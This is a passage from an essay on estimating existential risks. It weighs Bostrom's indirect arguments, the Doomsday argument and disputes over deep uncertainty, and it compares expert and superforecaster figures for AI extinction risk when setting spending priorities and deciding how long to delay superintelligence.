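Bostrom liked his "important constraints" because they need few guesses about future inventions. But by the combining rule, this also limits how much we can learn from them about any particular technology. Evidence that doesn't depend on how a technology works will usually be about equally likely whichever technology turns out to be the dangerous one.

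His claim that the indirect arguments constrain our estimates is more convincing for total risk and for combinations of beliefs than for individual hazards. If civilisations like ours are common, very few of them can go on to expand visibly. If they often run simulations of their ancestors, we can't be confident that we are outside one. Both points restrict what someone can consistently believe about humanity's future, but we can learn little from them about engineered viruses. The survival record sets the strongest limit, and that limit applies to natural hazards.

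A better defence of Bostrom is that indirect arguments can supply a starting probability. Beard and colleagues rate these arguments very low on everything except accessibility, but point out that starting probabilities matter especially when evidence is scarce. If one person starts at 20% and another at 1%, and both find evidence that halves the odds, they end up at about 11% and 0.5%, so the first estimate is still about 20 times the second. But different indirect arguments give very different starting probabilities. One version of the Doomsday argument gives humanity a less than 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, while another gives it a 20% chance of dying out within a century.

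Some people conclude that all such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. *Extinction of the human species* attributes "deep uncertainty" to the events being either very improbable or unprecedented. The risk analyst Granger Morgan has warned against using expert opinion on highly ambiguous questions where there may be no reliable expertise. Some futurists prefer to describe several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them.

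Beard and colleagues reply that governments have to set priorities and weigh measures that reduce one risk while increasing another. An official who refuses to estimate the probabilities still has to decide how much to spend on each hazard, and that decision implies some view of how likely each hazard is.

People can also agree on some decisions when their risk estimates differ widely. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Yet when the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 more researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. They disagreed only about how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks; in the final survey, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

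Other decisions depend much more on which estimate is used. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all other hazards add 0.1% a year while humanity waits for superintelligence. Even if waiting eliminated the risk from AI, the delay would reduce the total risk only if it lasted less than about four years on the superforecasters' estimate, 30 years on the experts', or 105 years on Ord's. The surveys are good enough to justify more research on AI safety, but not to choose between those delays.
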